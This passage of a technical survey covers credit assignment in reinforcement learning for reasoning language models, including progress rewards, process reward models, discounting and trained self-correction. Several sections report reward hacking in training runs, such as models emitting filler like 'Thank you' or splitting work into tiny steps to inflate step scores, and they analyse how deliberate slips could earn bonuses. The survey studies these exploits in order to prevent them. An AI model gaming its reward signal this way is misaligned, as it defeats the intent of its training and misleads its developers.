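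The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. But Qwen did not improve on olympiad problems, scoring 26.0% before training and 25.5% after. Its largest gain was on physics questions, where it scored 45.5% with SRPO and 26.9% with GRPO, though the SRPO score varied widely between runs. Cutting at a random thought produced most of the same gain, with a score of 39.8%. With OLMo, random cuts did worse than GRPO on physics (33.9% against 42.3%), while SRPO reached 54.5%, so the evidence that locating the error helps comes mainly from OLMo.

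The position of the cut also determines what the model practises. If the cut comes before the error, the model continues from text without the error and learns to avoid it. If the cut comes too late, the model continues from a trace that contains the error, so any success is a recovery. Masking keeps the error from being reinforced. Samanta and colleagues compared OLMo's cuts on coding problems with the judgment of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. About half came at or before the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the cut came too late. SRPO therefore trains some recovery unintentionally, since it aims to produce a model that solves problems directly.

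### Dividing up the final reward

Ielanskyi and colleagues measure progress without sampling continuations. They run the model over the finished trace and record the probability it gives, at the end of each segment, to the correct answer and to a reference solution. A segment's share of the final reward depends on how much it raised these probabilities. The shares should add up to 1 so that the trace's total reward stays the same, which they call return equivalence.

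Their main experiment may not satisfy this condition. Segments can have negative shares, and the trainer normalised the shares with the L1 norm, which usually means dividing by the sum of their absolute values. Changes of +0.3, −0.5 and +0.5 would then become shares of 0.23, −0.38 and 0.38, which add up to only 0.23. The shares in a trace without any falls would still add up to 1. The rule would then favour direct traces over equally successful ones that include a repair.

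With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and traces of up to 25,000 tokens, RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 47.5% on AIME 2026, compared with 85.0% and 44.2% for GRPO. On AIME 2025 it scored 58.3%, slightly below GRPO's 60.0%. Each test has 30 problems, so the differences amount to at most about two problems. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as without redistribution. It also required a worked solution to each problem, which most but not all datasets for this kind of training include.

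### Paying for progress

Once a trainer adds payments for progress to the terminal reward, the model may have something to gain besides correct answers. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra payments are safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any fixed function that assigns a number to each state, and let the trainer add the following bonus to every step from state s to state s′:

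$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bonus uses the same discount factor γ as the original task, the theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. For any bonus that does not have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it.

An undiscounted task (γ = 1) must also come to an end, and Φ must have the same value at every ending, usually zero. The reason is easy to see from the sum of the bonuses over a trace, in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

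$$\sum_{t} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt. If Φ also has the same value at the end of every attempt, they all receive the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot favour one over another.

For language models, the condition on endings does all the work. The state is the entire text so far, so a trainer can write any scheme of step bonuses in the required form by letting Φ be the total paid out up to that point. What matters is whether the total differs between finished traces. (A total that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is higher when it is, does no harm either.)

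The trace with prefix values 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 shows how three natural payment rules differ:

| Rule | Good method | Slip | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every change, including falls | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pay only rises | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pay only new highs | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A trace that went straight from 0.5 to 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.3 under every rule. Rewarding only rises therefore adds 0.5 for the detour. Rewarding every change subtracts that 0.5 when the value falls, and rewarding only new highs gives nothing for climbing back to an earlier high.

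The rules also treat endings differently. If the trace ends correctly, its value rises to 1, and the totals become 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. If it ends wrongly, its value falls to 0, and they become −0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. Rewarding every change is harmless because it adds the same amount for every success and the same smaller amount for every failure. Rewarding new highs also treats all successes alike, but it gives more to a failure that once came close. This slightly favors traces whose value swings before the answer is settled. Suppose two models are each right half the time. If one goes straight from 0.5 to a right or wrong answer, its average reward for new highs is 0.25. If the other first drifts to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, its average is 0.28.

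Whether rewarding only increases in progress would teach a model to make mistakes on purpose depends on how the trainer measures progress. If the trainer uses the true prefix value, and the model either returns to a prefix value of 0.8 after the slip or fails, the slip lowers the expected terminal reward by 0.5 and raises the expected bonus by only about 0.09. A slip that the model can always repair does not lower the prefix value, so repairing it earns no bonus.

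The danger is much greater if the trainer measures progress by stopping the model and making it answer immediately. Just after a wrong candidate answer, the forced answer will usually be wrong too, even if the model would have corrected itself in the next line. The measured value drops and then recovers after the correction, so the model gets the bonus without making its final answer worse. Bonuses for correcting a first answer can have the same weakness.

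### Two ways to keep detours from paying

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the rule that pays only for new highs. After each step k, the trainer appends the correct answer and calculates $\ell_k$, the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The payment for the step is

$$g_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = \max(h_{k-1},\ \ell_k)$$

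where h, the "Monotonic Historical Watermark", is the highest value so far and starts at the value for the prompt alone. The stated purpose is to prevent "pump-and-dump" behaviour, in which a model makes the correct answer less likely in order to make it more likely again later. The precaution makes sense here, because $\ell_k$ measures how ready the model is to answer immediately and not how likely it is to succeed in the end.

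The same work compares several ways of turning these measurements into one score per trace, using 84 school word problems. It checks how well each score tracks success rates estimated from sampled continuations. Rewarding new highs gives a rank correlation of 0.671, and counting every rise and fall gives 0.670. Counting rises in full but capping each fall at 0.1, which comes close to rewarding only rises, gives 0.411. The near-tie between the first two is unsurprising because the traces averaged fewer than three steps and had little room to fall and recover. These correlations do not show how the rules would shape a model in training.

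The rewards are calculated step by step, but the trainer adds them up, compares the totals within the group, and gives all the reasoning tokens in a trace the same advantage. Each total is the highest value the trace reached minus its starting value. The model therefore gets credit for the best point in its trace, but the step that reached that point gets no more credit than the others. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 73.0% on an English multiple-choice test, compared with 62.0% for GRPO and 64.0% before training. But the method also fine-tunes the model on its own correct traces, and the published comparisons do not isolate the effect of the watermark on training.

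In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a trace into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After an episode, they stop the model's thinking and make it give its best answer. The bonus for the episode is the change, whether up or down, in the success rate of these forced answers. Because falls are subtracted, the bonuses add up to the overall improvement from the first forced answer to the last, and a detour adds nothing to the total.

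The bonus comes from a broader goal of minimising cumulative regret. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best possible policy's success rate and the model's success rate if it had to answer at that point. If the best policy always succeeded, success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 would give a regret of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.6. A trace that stayed at 0.8 after first reaching it would have a regret of 1.1. Detours and slow progress therefore both increase regret, even when the total progress is the same.

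On mathematics problems, Qu and colleagues' method raised the starting models' accuracy by about two to three times as much as GRPO did, and was about 1.5 times as token-efficient. When they trained Llama 3.1 models to backtrack, the method was 1.6 to 1.7 times as token-efficient as GRPO.

### How models exploit step scores

A process reward model is a separate network that scores each step of a trace. It takes much less compute than sampling continuations, and it can give credit for good steps even when every attempt at the problem fails. But its scores are estimates that can be wrong, and a model trained on them can learn to write steps that score well without being better.

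Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Suppose the scores are +0.9 for the good method, −0.8 for the slip and +0.9 for the repair. Before the trainer subtracts a baseline, the three steps get 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9. The slip gets a positive total, and a model can raise every total by adding more steps that score well.

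Their alternative gives the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and zero to the steps after it. The same trace then gets −0.8, −0.8 and 0, and extra steps no longer add any reward.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. The process reward model scored general remarks about how to approach a problem higher than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to produce the remarks and skip the solution. By step 80, average accuracy on five tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training remained stable for over 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3%.

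Then, around step 270, the model began writing only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, which was another exploit. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so it gave these responses high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also checking final answers for a tenth of the problems, which raised average accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone. Most of that 5-point lead comes from one test of 40 problems, on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

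*Linking Process to Outcome* likewise attributes such exploits to step scores that are poorly connected to the final outcome. Using the minimum step score does not solve this problem. It also gives no credit for repairing an error, and it penalizes a corrected slip as heavily as one that ruins the answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same principle to train process reward models, citing the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The saying applies to a finished proof, but not to a trace in which the model can go back and correct a faulty step.

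### Rewarding the part before the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in rollouts that end with a wrong answer. They examined 3,000 such rollouts and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), works as follows:

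1. The model numbers its steps as it writes them.
2. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one. If it matches, every token in the rollout gets a value of 1.
3. If it does not match, the process reward model scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
4. Tokens before the error get 0.5, and tokens from the error onwards get 0.
5. The trainer averages these values within each rollout, then across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

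The effect depends on how many rollouts in the group succeed. Here are the advantages in a group of four if the rewarded opening makes up 40% of each failed rollout:

| Correct rollouts | Correct rollout | Opening of a failed rollout | Rest of a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

On easier problems, the "rewarded" opening still gets a smaller negative advantage. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising these negative values to zero. The top row matters most for exploration, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. For a simplified tree of reasoning H steps deep with few correct paths, they prove that a terminal reward needs on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while their reward needs on the order of H. At 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms,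 that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20.

They also offer more direct evidence that failed attempts contain useful openings. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed 32 times in a row but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct openings of those attempts. However, it continued 32 times from each of up to 32 openings, which gave it as many as 1,024 more attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would probably fail 32 times and then succeed at least once in 1,024 more attempts from scratch.

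The first version of VPPO rewarded every token before the first error. The model learned to exploit this by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that more text counted as correct before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of that text, a stretch as long as the problem statement.

With this correction, VPPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO over eight tests. The next table also gives Pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct, for AIME 2024 and 2025.

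| Model | Accuracy (Pass@1), GRPO | Accuracy (Pass@1), VPPO | Pass@128, untrained | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 35.4% | 47.0% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 38.0% | 48.6% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

The gains in Pass@128 suggest that VPPO preserves more varied approaches than GRPO. However, the two AIME tests have only 60 problems in total, so 3.5 points is about two problems. The third model also did slightly worse than GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts. A rival method that trains directly for Pass@K did about as well as VPPO at 128 attempts but was less accurate with a single attempt.

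VPPO treats a trace that errs, recovers and ends correctly just as GRPO does. The process reward model is not applied to it, and the slip gets the same positive advantage as the repair. Only the traces that fail make the slip less common. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time after the right step and 30% of the time after the slip. In GRPO the difference in expected reward is 0.5. In VPPO the right step also gets 0.5 in the 20% of traces that fail later, while the slip gets nothing when the trace fails. The right step's expected reward is therefore 0.9, and the difference grows to 0.6. If the model always repairs the slip, it succeeds 80% of the time either way, so the difference is zero in GRPO. In VPPO it is still 0.1, because of the reward for the right step in failed traces.

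A trace may contain a successful repair and then fail because of a second error. VPPO then makes the repair less likely, along with everything else after the first error. Over many rollouts, VPPO still reinforces repairs that make success more likely, because each token after the first error has a value of 1 if the trace succeeds and 0 if it fails, as in GRPO. But VPPO gives partial credit only for work before the first mistake, so a repair earns none if the trace later fails.

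## Exploration when early answers earn more

Many designs give a smaller reward for a correct answer the later it arrives, rather than rewarding progress. They are usually meant to save computation, because reasoning models often continue long after finding the answer. But the same pressure could stop a model from trying a second approach when the first one fails.

### Variety within a trace and across traces

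A model explores within a trace when it tries several approaches before answering. It explores across traces when repeated attempts at the same problem use different approaches. Researchers usually measure variety across traces with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts is correct.

Training can increase one kind of exploration and reduce the other. Suppose method A solves half of the problems of a certain type, and methods B and C solve a quarter each. Exactly one method works on each problem, and the model can only find out which by trying them.

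| Habit | Variety within a trace | Variety across traces | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries all three methods every time | High | None | 100% | 100% |
| Picks one method at random | None | High | 33% | 96% |
| Always uses method A | None | None | 50% | 50% |

If the reward leaves time for only one method, a model earns the most by always using A. Training would then turn a model that picks a method at random into one that always uses A. This would raise Pass@1 by 17 points and nearly halve Pass@8.

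Pass@K also rises when a model merely becomes more accurate, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more variety. *SPS* (2026) calls Pass@K "only an indirect proxy for exploration" and therefore also measures how similar a model's traces are.

### When it pays to stop

Suppose a model has written t tokens and would be right with probability p if it answered now. After Δ more tokens, its chance would be q. With a discount factor γ, answering now is worth $\gamma^t p$ and answering later is worth $\gamma^{t+\Delta} q$. Dividing both by $\gamma^t$ gives the condition for going on:

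$$\gamma^{\Delta} q > p$$

Suppose the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over another 500 tokens. With γ = 0.9999 per token, the expected discounted reward for continuing is 0.951 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is more than 0.6, so the model should continue. With γ = 0.999, it is only 0.606 × 0.8 = 0.49, so the model should stop and accept a 40% risk of being wrong. The break-even value of γ is about 0.9994. The model doesn't need to calculate this, because training makes the choice with the higher expected discounted reward more common.

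Whether it is better to continue or stop depends on the ratio of the two chances of success, not the difference. If 500 more tokens would raise the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 5%, continuing is worth about 0.03 with γ = 0.999, three times as much as stopping. A discount therefore does little to discourage exploration when the model has no answer yet, but is more likely to cut it short when the model has a plausible guess.

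With a flat penalty of 0.001 per token, deducted from right and wrong answers alike, the model would instead lose 0.5 on the same 500 tokens and gain only 0.04, so it should give up on the hard problem at once.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how accuracy keeps rising as the model thinks for longer, while discounted accuracy rises and then falls. Discounted accuracy peaks when the chance of being right starts growing by less than about 1 − γ of its current value per token. The paper also suggests training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible".

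The rule treats each problem separately, but the same model is trained on all of them. When every rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO turns even a mild discount into a strong preference for short traces. Such groups come mostly from easy problems, and the model could learn to stop early on those and then do the same on hard ones.

### Discounting the final answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that discounting need not cost any accuracy. They prove that, for any finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones with the shortest successful traces. The reason is visible in an approximation they derive for a policy with success rate p and average successful length L:

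$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so accuracy decides and length only breaks ties.

The theorem guarantees that a safe discount factor exists, but not that any particular value is safe, because how close to 1 it must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy succeeds 50% of the time with 1,000 tokens and another succeeds 51% of the time with 10,000. The discount factor must exceed 0.999997 before the more accurate policy earns the higher expected discounted reward.

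In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where K counted only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. For each model and dataset, they picked the discount that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training, so unchanged accuracy was partly a selection criterion.

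| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The AIME gain is fewer than two problems out of 30. Discounted models also sometimes got extra training rollouts to make up for their shorter traces, which may have helped them. In a separate sweep on GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts reliably shortened responses but could lower accuracy, as the stopping rule predicts.

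These traces are very short for a reasoning model, so there was little extended search to lose. The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, so they didn't measure variety across traces.

### Rewarding the first correct exit

A discount penalizes the model for all the time it uses, including the time it needs to find an answer. *S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) penalizes only the reasoning that follows the first correct answer.

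The trainer samples one full trace and cuts it at eight random points. At each cut, it inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering", and the model answers. The first correct answer earns 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, while wrong answers earn 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and it applies to the answer and all the reasoning before it.

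The next table shows a smaller example with three cuts. Each stretch of reasoning counts toward every answer given after it, so the last column adds up the advantages of those answers.

| Answer given after | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Total for the preceding 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | No | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | Yes | 1 | +0.56 | +0.44 |
| 3,000 tokens | Yes | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
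| 4,000 tokens (full trace) | Yes | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

Training reinforces the stretch of reasoning that turned a wrong answer into a right one and discourages everything after it. If the first correct answer had come after 9,000 tokens, it would still have received a reward of 1.

The totals for the opening cancel out because every answer shares it. However, the published formula also divides by length, so an opening gains if the earliest answers are right and loses if they are wrong. The method compares stopping points on one route rather than different routes. Dai, Yang and Si also filter the training problems so that each group contains a correct early answer, which removes problems the model can solve only by finishing its trace.

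The training shortened the traces of four reasoning models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, by 35% to 61% and raised their average accuracy over five tests by 0.7 to 6.1 points. The cuts were proportionally smaller on hard problems. Qwen3-14B, for instance, used 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 37% fewer on the harder AIME 2024.

Replacing the gradual decay with a harsher rule that rewarded only the first correct answer lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.3% to 69.6%, but barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K, which went from 96.1% to 95.9%. The AIME traces shortened only slightly, from 8,810 to 8,721 tokens, so lost search time cannot fully explain the drop. The harsher rule may have hurt accuracy by giving full credit to a lucky early guess and treating a sound derivation that comes later as a failure.

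Dai, Yang and Si say that their method does not harm exploration, because its accuracy is as good as GRPO's, but that comparison is evidence only about Pass@1.

### Decay over turns and rounds

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, apply the decay to whole answers. They had found that ordinary training with one answer per problem makes models repetitive. When such a model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time in about 70% of cases. In their training, the model receives only "try again" after a wrong answer and can then give another answer.

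One study compared three reward schedules on a 3-billion-parameter model. A correct answer on turn $n$ earned $0.5^n$ under the exponential schedule, $1 - 0.2(n - 1)$ under the linear one, and 1 under the constant one. Success rates within five turns were similar, but the model needed about 10% fewer actions per problem with the exponential schedule.

Thinking longer before each answer does not reduce the reward here, so the decay gives the model a reason to compare approaches privately instead of using the checker to test guesses. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reflects more before answering, but counting actions cannot confirm this. They rely on a separate penalty for repeated answers to encourage variety. The share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

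In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models that reason in rounds. After each round, the model writes a summary, and the next round starts from the problem and that summary alone. Training allows up to five rounds, and the reward for a correct answer shrinks with the number used. They tried three schedules:

| Rounds used | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
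| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By the stopping rule, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly after one round should start a second only if another round would raise that chance above 62.5% under the quadratic schedule, 75% under the linear one, or 81% under the logarithmic one.

The linear and logarithmic schedules reduced the number of rounds much faster. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it collapsed on all three tests under the linear schedule and declined on the two AIME tests under the logarithmic one. The quadratic schedule stayed stable. Yan and colleagues conclude that the steeper schedules taught the model to stop before it had reasoned enough. The fall in rounds fits that explanation, but accuracy fell less sharply under the logarithmic schedule than under the linear one, even though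 the logarithmic schedule is steeper, so training instability may also have played a part.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even the quadratic schedule lowered accuracy, from 91.6% to 90.0% on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, and from 50.9% to 44.0% on AIME 2024. The average number of tokens fell from 20,000 to 10,700.

### More approaches, less patience

A discount can also increase the number of approaches in a trace without improving the search. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports PPO experiments with different discount factors for the correctness reward. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had first learned to write long traces by imitating another model. The researchers counted the word "alternatively" to estimate how often the model switched approach.

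Lower discount factors led the model to switch approaches more often, dropping those that did not quickly lead to an answer. In one example with γ = 0.99, it considers several ways to solve an equation, writes that one "seems complicated" and, without working it through, looks for a better one.

Accuracy fell as switching rose. With the discount on a separate repetition penalty held at 0.99, the model scored 57.8% on MATH-500 with γ = 1, 55.2% with γ = 0.999 and 47.9% with γ = 0.99. The last score is below the model's 50.4% before reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the scores were 3.8%, 1.7% and 0.2%.

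The researchers think this happened because only the tokens just before the answer received much reward, so the model undervalued intermediate steps. Their formula supports this explanation because it uses a common shortcut that turns a discount into a weight on late tokens.

The reward scheme suggests a second explanation. Wrong answers earned negative rewards, down to −10 for short traces, and discounting shrinks negative rewards as well as positive ones. A model that was likely to be wrong could therefore reduce its penalty by starting another approach and delaying its answer. Under either explanation, the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding early answers more, but it does show that the number of approaches is a poor measure of useful exploration.

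### Less waste or less search

If late reasoning were mostly waste, shortening it should do no more harm on hard problems than on easy ones. The next table compares each design with similar training that does not reward shorter traces. Dai, Yang and Si ran the "length penalty" as a baseline. It lowers the reward for correct answers that are longer than average. The figures are changes in accuracy, averaged over the models in each comparison.

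| Design | Models | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 2 | GSM8K: +0.1 points | MATH: 0.0 points |
| Length penalty | 4 | GSM8K: −0.5 | AIME 2024: −3.9 |
| S-GRPO | 4 | GSM8K: +0.5 | AIME 2024: +1.1 |
| InftyThink+, quadratic | 2 | MATH-500: −1.5 | AIME 2024: −5.1 |

The length penalty and the quadratic schedule both did more harm on the harder test, which supports the objection that rewarding early answers removes useful search. Much of the length penalty's average drop comes from one model, which lost 10.8 points. S-GRPO shows that reasoning can be made much shorter without such a loss, at least when the model isn't penalized for the time before its first correct answer. Yan and colleagues also found evidence that long search can be useful. When efficiency wasn't rewarded, models allowed up to ten rounds in training did better on AIME than models limited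 to three.

The size of the penalty also affects accuracy and response length. In *ExpThink* (2026), correct but long-winded answers earn a reduced reward. When that reward was zero, the same as for a wrong answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short responses and lost accuracy. Raising the reward to 0.3 recovered some of the lost accuracy. At 0.7, accuracy on most tests was 2 to 7 points higher than with the method's standard setting, but responses were over 50% longer.

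Some designs penalise length less on harder problems, where search is most likely to be needed. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises responses that come close to the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty on correct ones by the problem's success rate across rollouts, raised to a power. If that power is 1, a correct response to a problem that the model solves one time in ten gets a ninth of the penalty that an equally long one gets on a problem solved nine times in ten.

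*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes part of the harm that length penalties cause on hard problems to how rollouts are compared within a group. Wrong rollouts receive no length penalty, so when most of a group is wrong, the few correct rollouts all look too long. Comparing length separately from correctness improved accuracy on the hardest level of problems by 1.2%, with only marginal gains on the easiest. Some of the damage from length penalties may therefore come from how trainers calculate advantages, not from penalizing length itself.

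Among these studies of shorter reasoning, only the same work tests how the penalty affects Pass@K. Its method scored higher than the baseline on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 at every K from 1 to 16. This is evidence against a general loss of variety, although higher accuracy per attempt could produce the same result. A test with at most 16 attempts would also miss most solutions that a model finds only once in a hundred tries. In their work on VPPO, Liu and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per question to estimate Pass@K up to 128.

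## Backtracking that repairs an error

Having time for a second approach helps only if the model uses it well. A backtrack can rescue a failing attempt, but it can also swap one guess for another or throw away a right answer. It counts as real error recovery if it meets three conditions, which researchers can test by running the model again:

1. Without the backtrack, the model would probably have ended on a wrong answer. Researchers can cut the trace just before the backtrack, stop the model from reconsidering, and see how often it ends wrong.
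2. The backtrack responds to the error. If they replace the error with a correct step and let the model continue, it should backtrack much less often.
3. The model gives up right answers less readily than wrong ones. This takes many traces to measure.

Researchers could correct the slip in the trace for 37 × 48 by changing "276" to "296" and the total to 1776. If the model still goes back and tries rounding 48 to 50, it is backtracking out of habit rather than to repair an error.

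*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) includes an example in which a model may have corrected its answer by luck. The task is to find the maximum of a² + b² + c² + d² for nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The model settles on ¼, which is actually the minimum. It then writes that the previous step is incorrect and that the maximum is 1, the upper bound it found earlier. This is correct, but the model gives no reason for rejecting ¼, and it had derived the bound by wrongly reversing an inequality. Researchers could test whether the model detected the error by asking for the minimum instead and checking whether it abandons ¼ just as often.

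A rise in accuracy after reconsideration is not enough to show that a model recovers from errors, because a model that always changes its answer can also become more accurate. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model's first choice is right 30% of the time. Switching every time corrects every wrong answer and raises accuracy to 70%. Such a model can be ruled out because it also abandons every right answer, which shows that its switches don't depend on errors.

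It is also not enough for a model to give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. A model that ignores its first answer and solves each problem afresh will correct 37.5% of its wrong answers and lose 25% of its right ones, but its overall accuracy will stay at 60%.

### SCoRe and the second attempt

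The reward bonus for self-correction goes back to *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Its method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at each problem. After the first, the model receives a fixed instruction to correct any error there might be, whether its answer was right or wrong. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

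Simpler kinds of training did not fix this. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pairs of attempts that included right answers left unchanged, it scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer improved both attempts but did not widen the gap between them, and this model also soon stopped changing its answers.

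On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct its first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. Because the reward doesn't favour correction, the model can learn to repeat its first attempt instead, which has been called behaviour collapse.

SCoRe tries to prevent the collapse in two stages. In the first, the trainer rewards only the second answer and heavily penalises any drift in the first attempts, so the model has to improve its second attempts while its first ones stay much as they were. In the second stage, the trainer rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

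$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving out the penalties for drift, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

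Kumar and colleagues state in an appendix that all their experiments credited the tokens of each attempt only with that attempt's own reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between attempts. (The exact gradient of their published objective, which adds the two rewards, would credit the first attempt with both.) The model therefore gains nothing by deliberately getting the first answer wrong, whereas it could if the first attempt were also credited with the 11 points. They also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α = 1, and the model still ended up not correcting its answers.

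This way of assigning credit also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt earns $11r_2 - 10r_1$ in total. By the time the model starts that attempt, $r_1$ is already fixed, and subtracting a fixed amount does not change the average update. The bonus therefore works, on average, like a token weight that multiplies the second attempt's reward by 11. As the table shows, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was.

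The next table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and for Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a programming test. The last two rows are calculated from the published shares of problems whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, SCoRe | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
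| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 9.7% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 31.9% |
| Right first answers lost | 30.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point gain in self-correction on mathematics, with the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second rising from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

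The bonus itself made a modest difference. Without it, the gap on mathematics was 2.6 points instead of 4.4, a difference of about nine problems out of 500. Without the first stage, the gap was 2.2 points.

After training, the model corrects wrong answers far more often than it changes right answers to wrong ones. Solving each problem afresh could explain this net gain only if second attempts were better in general, which they might be, given how heavily the training weights them. But Kumar and colleagues observed that the model often repeats the sound parts of its first solution and revises only the faulty ones, which suggests that it responds to particular errors. They did not compare its behaviour after right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

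### Crediting only the repair

If the trainer credits a whole successful trace, it also credits the mistake the model had to repair. Several later methods separate the two.

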